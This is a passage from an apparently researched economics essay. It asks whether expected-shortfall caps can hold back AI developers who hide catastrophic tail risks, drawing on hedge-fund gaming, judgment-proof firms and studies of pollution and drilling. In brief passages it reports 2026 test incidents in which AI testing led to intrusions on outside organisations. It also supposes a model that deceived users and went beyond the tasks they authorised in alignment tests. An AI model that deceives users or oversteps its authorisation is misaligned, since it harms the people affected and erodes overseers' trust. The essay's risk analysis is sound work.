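The incidents are weaker evidence that developers exploit such gaps. Nothing in the disclosures suggests damage near $1 billion, or that a company arranged its tests to avoid a rule. The tests were meant to find dangers before release. But a cap that counted only released products would give developers a reason to do more of their risky work internally.

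The regulator could add testing to its model, but it would need to know how often tests go wrong, and the victims might not be able to tell it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed the fourth incident, which it found while gathering records for an outside investigator. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic's testing before release also "did not anticipate" the incidents.

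### Whether a hidden gamble can grow

In Armstrong and Brigo's theorem, the trader defeats the cap by enlarging his gamble without limit at a constant price, but an AI developer has less freedom to do this.

Copies of a trained AI model are cheap to make, but each needs computing power to run, and customers will pay less for the ten-millionth copy than for the first. Suppose every million copies cost $2 billion a year to run. The first million earn $10 billion, the second $5 billion, the third $2.5 billion and the fourth $1.25 billion. The developer will stop at three million copies, with a profit of $11.5 billion. A trader with an ES-arbitrage has no such stopping point, because in theory his millionth unit earns as much as his first.

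The developer also has no market where it could sell unlimited insurance against AI disasters. With catastrophe bonds, developers would instead pay investors to take on the risk. Any profit from a hidden danger has to come from the developer's ordinary business.

The theorem's conclusion that a trader can gain as much under a cap as without one therefore doesn't fully carry over to AI. But the public could be in serious danger even when the developer's profits are far from unlimited. Suppose each of the three million copies has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of starting a disaster that does $100 billion of harm. The combined chance is 0.3% a year, which gives an ES of $30 billion at a tail level of 1%. If the regulator's model omits the disaster, the project will be judged to meet a $1 billion cap at the scale the developer would have chosen without one.

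A developer who hides a danger also needs less ingenuity than the trader. To defeat a net cap in a financial market, the trader has to find a disaster that the market overprices by a factor of at least 1/p, and may have to keep exchanging his gamble for one with a rarer and larger loss. The developer needs only one profitable project with one danger that the regulator's model omits. The public's potential loss then depends on the project, because the cap does not limit it.

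### Why a clean record reveals little

A regulator can learn little about whether it has underestimated a developer's risk from a decade without a disaster. A developer with a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a disaster has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without one. If the regulator initially thinks the developer is equally likely to run this risk or no risk at all, ten disaster-free years lower the probability that it runs the risk only from 50% to 49.75%. Ruling out a 1-in-1,000 annual risk with 95% confidence would take almost 3,000 disaster-free years for one developer, or about 600 for five equally risky developers.

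The past may also be a poor guide if danger appears suddenly. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes a simple mathematical model in which an AI system does no harm until some property of it, such as the resources it uses, crosses a critical value. The harm then jumps and can be extremely large. Perrier offers no evidence that real AI systems behave this way, but a regulator could not rule it out from a clean record, because a system still below its critical value would have one too.

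Investors have a similar difficulty with hedge funds, many of which do not disclose how they invest. In *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, Foster and Young (2010) prove that unskilled managers can use hidden tail risks to collect a large part of the fees meant for skilled ones. An earlier working paper, *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007), explains the method.

Suppose an unskilled manager has $100 million and wants to beat a standard investment, such as government bonds, by 10% this year. He sells options that will pay out $110 million if an event occurs that traders think has a 1-in-11 chance. The buyers give him $10 million for them, and he puts the whole $110 million into the bonds. If the event doesn't occur, he has beaten the bonds by 10%. If it does, the fund loses everything. If he repeats this every year, he has at least a 38.6% chance of beating the bonds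 ten years in a row. With typical fees, he can expect to earn more than $40 million over the decade without adding any value.

Paying the manager later does not solve the problem. If the fund survives for ten years, it will have grown to about $352 million, and the larger bonus at the end makes up for the risk of never receiving it. Penalties don't solve it either, because any penalty that keeps out the unskilled manager also keeps out the skilled one. Suppose each must deposit $10 million and forfeits it if the fund collapses. A skilled manager could have turned that money into $25.9 million by investing it himself (ignoring the return on bonds), so he will accept the job only for fees above $15.9 million. At $15.9 million, the unskilled manager breaks even, because he has a 38.6% chance of earning the fees and a 61.4% chance of losing the deposit.

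Foster and Young add that investors face the same danger whether the manager is a fraud or sincerely believes, after a run of good luck, that he can outsmart the market. According to *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, no pay scheme can distinguish skilled managers from unskilled ones by their returns alone, and reforms such as delayed bonuses will not stop the gaming unless managers also reveal their positions and strategies.

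The comparison with AI is imperfect because the manager's trick depends on a market for options, which in one way makes him easier to catch. When options are fairly priced, accepting a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of collapse yields a false gain of only about 0.1% a year. To fake 10% a year, he has to take a much larger risk, and his fund will probably collapse within the decade. But the money a developer saves by skipping a precaution has no fixed relation to the danger. The developer might save $1 billion by accepting a one-in-a-million risk or a 1-in-1,000 risk, and its record would probably look the same for decades in either case.

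Unlike the investors, who see only past returns, the regulator can test an AI system before an accident happens. But good test results are also a kind of track record, and the incidents of 2026 began in tests that were supposed to be safe. The regulator would have to examine how the developer trains, tests and controls its systems, which is the counterpart of a fund manager's positions and strategies.

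### What evidence would settle the question

Forecasts that outsiders can check would show how large the regulator's errors usually are. Murray and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If damage then stays the same, its builders know they have to review the model. An independent auditor could collect such forecasts from developers and regulators before the events and publish the results.

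Checking forecasts against outcomes works best for fairly common events. If the auditor collected 1,000 forecasts that each gave some failure a 1% chance, about ten failures should occur if the forecasts were accurate. Thirty would suggest that the true chances were about three times as high. But 1,000 forecasts of one-in-a-million disasters would probably be followed by no disasters, even if the true chances were a hundred times higher. Audited forecasts could therefore give a reasonable value of m for ordinary accidents, but the regulator would have to guess how much worse its estimates were for catastrophes.

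Better incident data would replace some of the guesses. Anterola and colleagues want to know how often criminals get past identity checks, evade monitoring, take over customers' accounts or steal an AI model's weights. Some of these figures may not be public. The researchers expect incident reports under California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act to help. Developers would also have to report failures during testing and internal use, including harmless ones, to fill the gap that the 2026 incidents revealed.

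Neither kind of evidence would show whether developers know about the gaps in the regulator's model. To find out, the regulator would need to see the developers' own estimates. If a developer's private estimates of the probability of disaster were higher than the regulator's for the projects it pursued, but not for those it dropped, it would probably be choosing projects whose risk the regulator underestimates. If the two sets of estimates agreed and both later proved too low, the cause would be shared ignorance. Punishing concealment would then achieve little, and a lower tail level would help more.

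Anthropic has granted unusually wide access to METR, the independent evaluator investigating its test incidents. METR can read records from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement is voluntary, and its first term is eight weeks. A regulator would need permanent access, backed by law. It would also have to require developers to write down their estimates before each major project, because a company that only had to hand over existing estimates could avoid making any.

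## Whether AI developers would seek tail risk

The case against an expected-shortfall cap assumes that owners who can lose only their company will take advantage of that limit, but they may not act on the incentive. A regulator with full access to a developer's private estimates might find nothing worse than honest mistakes. Jensen and Meckling left the size of the problem as an empirical question, and economists have since studied it in chemicals, shipping and oil, where one accident can bankrupt a firm.

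### Moving hazards into small companies

In 1973, the American company Allied Chemical subcontracted its production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm owned and run by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust soon covered the plant's floor, and fumes from the plant sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined Life Sciences $3.8 million but never collected it, because by then the firm was worth $32. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, give this as a well-known example of a large company leaving dangerous work to a firm that can't pay for the damage.

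Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, tested whether such arrangements were common. They studied hazards that cause disease years after exposure, a delay that gives a company time to arrange its affairs before anyone sues. Using data on small firms that entered the American economy between 1967 and 1980, they linked the changes in liability rules of the early 1970s to substantial changes in how often small corporations entered risky industries. Later evidence is less clear. In states that made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up toxic sites, Alberini and Austin found that smaller firms were associated with more pollution releases, but the number of small firms had not necessarily grown, since existing ones may have specialised in riskier work.

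Shipowners have protected themselves in a similar way. If each tanker belongs to a separate company, the victims of an oil spill cannot claim the rest of the fleet. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) reports that single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers in American trade in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Some shippers were preparing to split their fleets when the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 effectively removed the dollar limits on liability, but figures eleven years apart can't show how much of the rise was due to the act. One Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, and to bear the liability, for 10 cents a barrel or more.

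The owners did all this deliberately to reduce what they could lose, but that doesn't show that they went on to run more dangerous ships or plants. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that one extra layer of subsidiaries is associated with 39% more toxic emissions. This is only a correlation, and companies in dirtier businesses have more reason to add layers.

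### What firms did when their liability changed

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied something closer to an experiment. American law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, which costs an average of $43 million for each site on the EPA's priority list. If a subsidiary goes bankrupt, the government may try to collect from its parent company. Until 1998, some federal appeals courts allowed this whenever the parent had been able to control the subsidiary, while others required the parent to have run the polluting plant itself. The Supreme Court then adopted the narrower rule nationwide, which gave parents new protection in regions where courts had used the broader rule and changed little elsewhere.

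Over the next five years, plants in the newly protected regions increased their toxic ground pollution by about 5–9% relative to plants elsewhere. They also made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to equipment and processes. Output and employment barely changed, so the extra pollution apparently came from firms saving money on precautions rather than producing more. The increase came mainly from financially weak subsidiaries and from plants whose parent companies were near financial distress or already had environmental liabilities.

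Texas changed the incentive in the opposite direction with a 2001 law that required oil and gas producers to insure against environmental damage they could not pay for themselves. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, compared firms before and after the rule applied to them. It took effect for each firm when it renewed its annual licence between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so no firm could choose a later date.

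Small firms reacted most. Among the smallest fifth of producers, 28% left the industry that year, up from 16.5% the year before, while the rate for the largest fifth stayed at about 7%. Boomhower found that the number of wells abandoned by small firms that closed fell from about nine to about three for every 100 sites they operated. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% with Louisiana as a comparison. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), many of the small firms with the worst environmental records left the market, and production shifted to larger firms that followed the rules.

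Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to firms, so the blowout figures cover the whole state and don't prove that small firms caused the improvement. Still, the Texas and EPA results both support Shavell's prediction that firms take less care when they expect to avoid paying for some of the harm they cause. The damage in both cases was modest compared with an AI catastrophe, and the Texas firms were tiny, with three-fifths of them earning less than about $251,000 a year.

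### Why distressed oil companies took less risk

In *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, Gilje (2016) found the opposite for commercial risk. He studied 184 American oil and gas companies between 1997 and 2010. They could choose between exploratory wells, which search for new reserves and failed 26% of the time, and development wells, which are drilled in proven fields and failed 4% of the time. In 13% of the annual records, a company found reserves worth at least ten times what it had spent on exploring. A well also takes only a few months to drill, so a company close to bankruptcy could hope that a lucky find would save it.

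The companies with the most debt nevertheless put about a fifth less of their investment into high-risk projects. Since cautious companies may find it easier to borrow, Gilje also used the price shocks of 1998 and 2008 to compare companies that had similar debts beforehand but different mixes of oil and gas. The estimated chance of default rose from 3% to 44% in the group that the shocks hurt most, and from 4% to 18% in the other group. The harder-hit companies cut their investment risk relative to the others.

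Lenders seem to be the main reason for the cuts, which were largest at companies with bank loans, debts due soon and strict financial covenants, even though no covenant mentioned exploration. Reputation may also have mattered. Gilje quotes Jensen and Meckling's own remark that owners who will need outside money again can benefit from "sainthood". Other research is divided. Gilje cites a study of 31 distressed companies that found no unusually risky investments. In another study he cites, distressed firms invested more when volatility was high, as risk-shifting theory predicts.

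The pollution and drilling results are compatible because a bank can refuse to renew a loan, while the neighbours of a chemical plant have no such power. A company short of cash can reassure its bank by cutting both exploration and pollution control, but the second cut exposes the neighbours to more pollution. Akey and Appel suggest a similar explanation for their own results, that firms near distress gave up pollution control to free money for more urgent needs.

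### When limited assets make care cheaper

*Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) points out that limited assets can also lead a firm to take more care. If an accident would bankrupt the firm, the victims can't collect any money it has already spent on safety. When the chance of an accident is q, a dollar of care therefore costs the owners only 1 − q dollars. At a 20% chance, it costs them 80 cents.

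Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, put this into a version of Shavell's model. With assets y and spending on care x, a firm that cannot pay for the whole harm chooses x so that

−q′(x)(y − x) = 1 − q(x).

The left side is the expected liability that one more dollar of care saves, and the right side is what that dollar costs the owners. The best level of care for society satisfies −q′(x)h = 1, where h is the full harm. The firm therefore takes too much care only if the share of the harm it could not pay is smaller than the probability of the accident.

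With a 20% chance of an accident, a firm that could pay for 90% of the harm would take too much care. If the chance were one in a million, the firm would do so only if it could pay for more than 99.9999% of the harm. For a $10 trillion disaster, that would leave less than $10 million unpaid. Beard's effect therefore can't offset limited liability in the disasters that an ES cap is meant to prevent.

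Van ’t Veld and colleagues show that excess care also disappears in a firm that has no debt and pays its spare cash to shareholders, since money not spent on safety would reach the owners before any accident. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, find no excess care when a precaution reduces the severity of an accident but not its probability. A developer deciding whether to invest in containment would be in that position.

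### A company worth over a trillion dollars

The leading AI developers are far richer than the firms in these studies. In the earlier examples, the developer had only $100 billion to lose. The next table compares that developer with one worth $1.75 trillion, assuming that a disaster costs the owners the full harm or the whole value of the company, whichever is less. Each disaster has an expected harm of $10 million a year.

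| Annual chance and size of disaster | Owners' expected loss, $100 billion company | Owners' expected loss, $1.75 trillion company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000, $100 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| 1 in 100,000, $1 trillion | $1 million | $10 million |
| 1 in a million, $10 trillion | $100,000 | $1.75 million |
| 1 in 10 million, $100 trillion | $10,000 | $175,000 |

For the richer company's owners, limited liability makes no difference in a $1 trillion disaster. It matters only in a disaster as costly as a severe pandemic or worse. The cutoff moves with the share price. If the shares of a company worth $1.5 trillion rose by 45%, the most its owners could lose would rise to about $2.2 trillion.

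The table probably understates what a smaller disaster would cost them. Much of a developer's market value comes from expected future profits, which could vanish if customers left or a government shut the company down. Suppose an accident that did $100 billion of harm would also destroy the developer's entire $1.75 trillion market value. A 1-in-10,000 annual chance of that accident would cost the owners an expected $175 million a year, more than 17 times the expected harm. They would have a very strong reason to prevent it, even though victims could never collect most of the lost value.

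But if a $100 billion accident would destroy the company, a $10 trillion accident would cost the owners nothing extra. Replacing a 1-in-10,000 chance of the smaller accident with a one-in-a-million chance of the larger one would reduce their expected losses by about $173 million a year, compared with about $8 million if damages were their only loss. A valuable company with a fragile reputation therefore has a strong reason to avoid accidents, but less reason to care how large they are.

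Competitors would bear part of the reputational damage. Trout compares this danger to the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. He treats the industry's reputation as a collective action problem, in which each developer pays for its own precautions while its rivals share the benefit.

### Shareholders, staff and personal danger

Asset substitution in its original form takes money from lenders. A developer that raises its money by selling shares has few lenders, so its shareholders bear most of the loss if a risky research project fails. But the danger to accident victims doesn't depend on debt. In van ’t Veld and colleagues' model, firms have no debt, yet those worth less than the largest possible damage still take too little care.

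Equity funding also removes the restraint that Gilje found in oil companies, because a developer with no bank loans has no covenants to breach. Its shareholders can monitor it, but they share the profits from a dangerous project and pay for only part of the harm. Diversified investors are a partial exception, because a $10 trillion disaster would hurt many of their other holdings.

AI companies pay many employees partly in shares, and these employees, like the owners, can lose no more than their shares are worth. Someone with $5 million in shares loses $5 million in any disaster that destroys the company, however much harm it does. An employee whose savings are mostly in one company may be more cautious about ruin than an investor with many holdings. Stock options encourage more risk, because they gain from large rises in the share price and can't fall below zero. In Akey and Appel's data,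 the extra pollution came from companies whose executives' pay rewarded volatility. The increase was also larger at plants with publicly traded parents, and Akey and Appel suggest that differences in share-based pay may explain this.

A catastrophe might kill a developer's owners and staff, which counts against the assumption that their losses stop at the value of the company. But this adds less to their expected losses than one might expect. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and each life is worth $10 million. Each person's expected loss is then $10, which adds up to $50,000 for 5,000 owners and employees and $80 billion for the world's 8 billion people. An owner or employee who wants to live has a reason to avoid extinction, but a purely selfish one would accept this risk for an $11 bonus.

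### The race for market share

Friedman describes AI development as a race in which the first company to sell a much better model might gain customers, cheaper capital and perhaps geopolitical influence. A developer that moves staff and computing power from capabilities to safety may fall behind rivals that do not. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is a competitor, said he had held back on AI and humanoid robots until he concluded that others would build them anyway, and that he would "rather be a participant". A developer who thinks this way can take large risks even with unlimited liability, because he believes most of the danger would exist without him.

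The race gives less valuable developers a stronger incentive to skip precautions. Suppose that skipping a precaution adds $1 billion to a developer's value by getting its product to market sooner, but also adds a 0.1% chance of a disaster that destroys the company. For a developer worth $1.75 trillion, the expected loss is $1.75 billion, so it keeps the precaution. For one worth $50 billion, the expected loss is only $50 million, so it skips the precaution. With these numbers, any developer worth less than $1 trillion would skip it.

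A high valuation does not guarantee caution, though, because the valuation may depend on staying ahead. If keeping the precaution gave a rival an extra 1% chance of overtaking the leader and halving the leader's value, the leader would lose $8.75 billion on average by keeping it. That is five times its expected loss from the disaster, so it would skip the precaution too.

A struggling AI developer can gamble by leaving out tests and safeguards, which saves cash. Akey and Appel found distressed firms saving money in this way. Gilje found that struggling oil companies became more careful, but they had to spend cash to gamble on exploration, so that result may not apply to AI developers. Trout adds that founders of young, venture-backed companies tend to be overconfident, so a trailing developer may underestimate the danger as well as having little to lose.

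### Tail-seeking and neglect

A developer might expose the public to extreme losses by deliberately seeking projects whose damage could exceed what its owners can lose. It might also do so through neglect, if it compares projects on their likely profits and never examines losses that would bankrupt it anyway.

In Armstrong and Brigo's theorems, the trader gains nothing from a larger loss but minds it too little, so a developer who merely neglects tail risk meets their condition on utility. However, they also assume that the trader searches every permitted position for the best one, which a neglectful developer does not do.

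Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a project with a likely profit of $5 billion and a 0.1% chance of doing $100 billion of net harm. At a tail level of 1%, the project's net ES is $5.5 billion, so a net cap of zero forbids it. A neglectful developer drops the project or makes it safer. A tail-seeker looks for a version with the same likely profit and a 0.01% chance of $495 billion in net harm, which passes because its net ES is zero. The cap therefore restrains only the neglectful developer, and even that developer's original project would pass if its likely profit were high enough.

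The studies of real firms document a good deal of neglect, such as abandoned wells and missing pollution controls, as well as deliberate efforts to limit owners' losses, such as single-ship companies. None of them reports firms choosing the risk of a rarer, larger accident over that of a smaller, more likely one, though none set out to look for that choice. The evidence that firms take too little care when others bear the losses is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they seek tail risk. A gross-harm cap suits the problem of too little care well, because it gives a developer a reason to examine losses it would otherwise ignore.

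### What a shelved model would show

A developer's decisions about its own models could also be evidence of how it treats catastrophic risk. An example would be a leading developer cancelling the release of a finished model because it deceived users and went beyond the tasks they had authorised in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

The decision to hold back the model would be evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, in which competition forces leading developers to release every finished model. It would be weaker evidence about whether developers would seek tail risk. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and lawsuits and lost customers would cost the developer money long before the damage reached the value of the company. A developer indifferent to trillion-dollar disasters might therefore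 make the same decision, especially if a better model were nearly ready and the delay would cost little.

Suppose a developer that took catastrophes seriously would shelve such a model 90% of the time, and one that ignored them would do so half the time for commercial reasons. If the two kinds of developer were equally likely to begin with, the chance that this developer takes catastrophes seriously is now about 64%. Outsiders also couldn't tell how many models developers had released despite similar doubts. It would be stronger evidence if a developer gave up a profitable model that worked well for customers, solely because of a small chance of a disaster larger than the company could pay for.

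### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could repeat Akey and Appel's method if a new law changed who pays for AI catastrophes without changing liability for smaller accidents. If developers then spent more on preventing or containing the largest disasters, limited liability had probably been holding that spending down. If their spending didn't change, competition or overconfidence might be what keeps it low. The comparison would be weak because there are only a handful of frontier developers, whereas Akey and Appel had 6,953 parent companies and Gilje had 184 firms.

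Researchers could also test the judgment-proof argument by tracking a developer's precautions as its value changes. If the argument is right, the developer will take weaker precautions against disasters that would cost more than the company is worth when its value falls. A developer that neglects such disasters out of habit would do so at any share price. Researchers would need to separate this effect from ordinary budget cuts, perhaps by comparing spending on catastrophic risks with spending on everyday product faults.

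Corporate structure is easier to observe. If developers began placing their most dangerous research in thinly funded subsidiaries, as shipowners did with tankers, that would show they had considered the limits of their liability. A regulator could require them to report which legal entity runs each project and what assets that entity holds.

The most direct evidence would come from how developers respond to a cap. A regulator could calculate the expected shortfall of their projects for a year or two without enforcing a limit, then begin to enforce one and compare the designs. Developers who had merely neglected tail risk would mostly shrink projects or add safeguards. Those seeking it would keep their likely profits but switch to projects whose possible disasters were rarer and larger, and many of these projects would fall just below the limit. The regulator could detect that shift only if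 it recorded the probability and size of each possible disaster separately, because the expected shortfall could stay the same.
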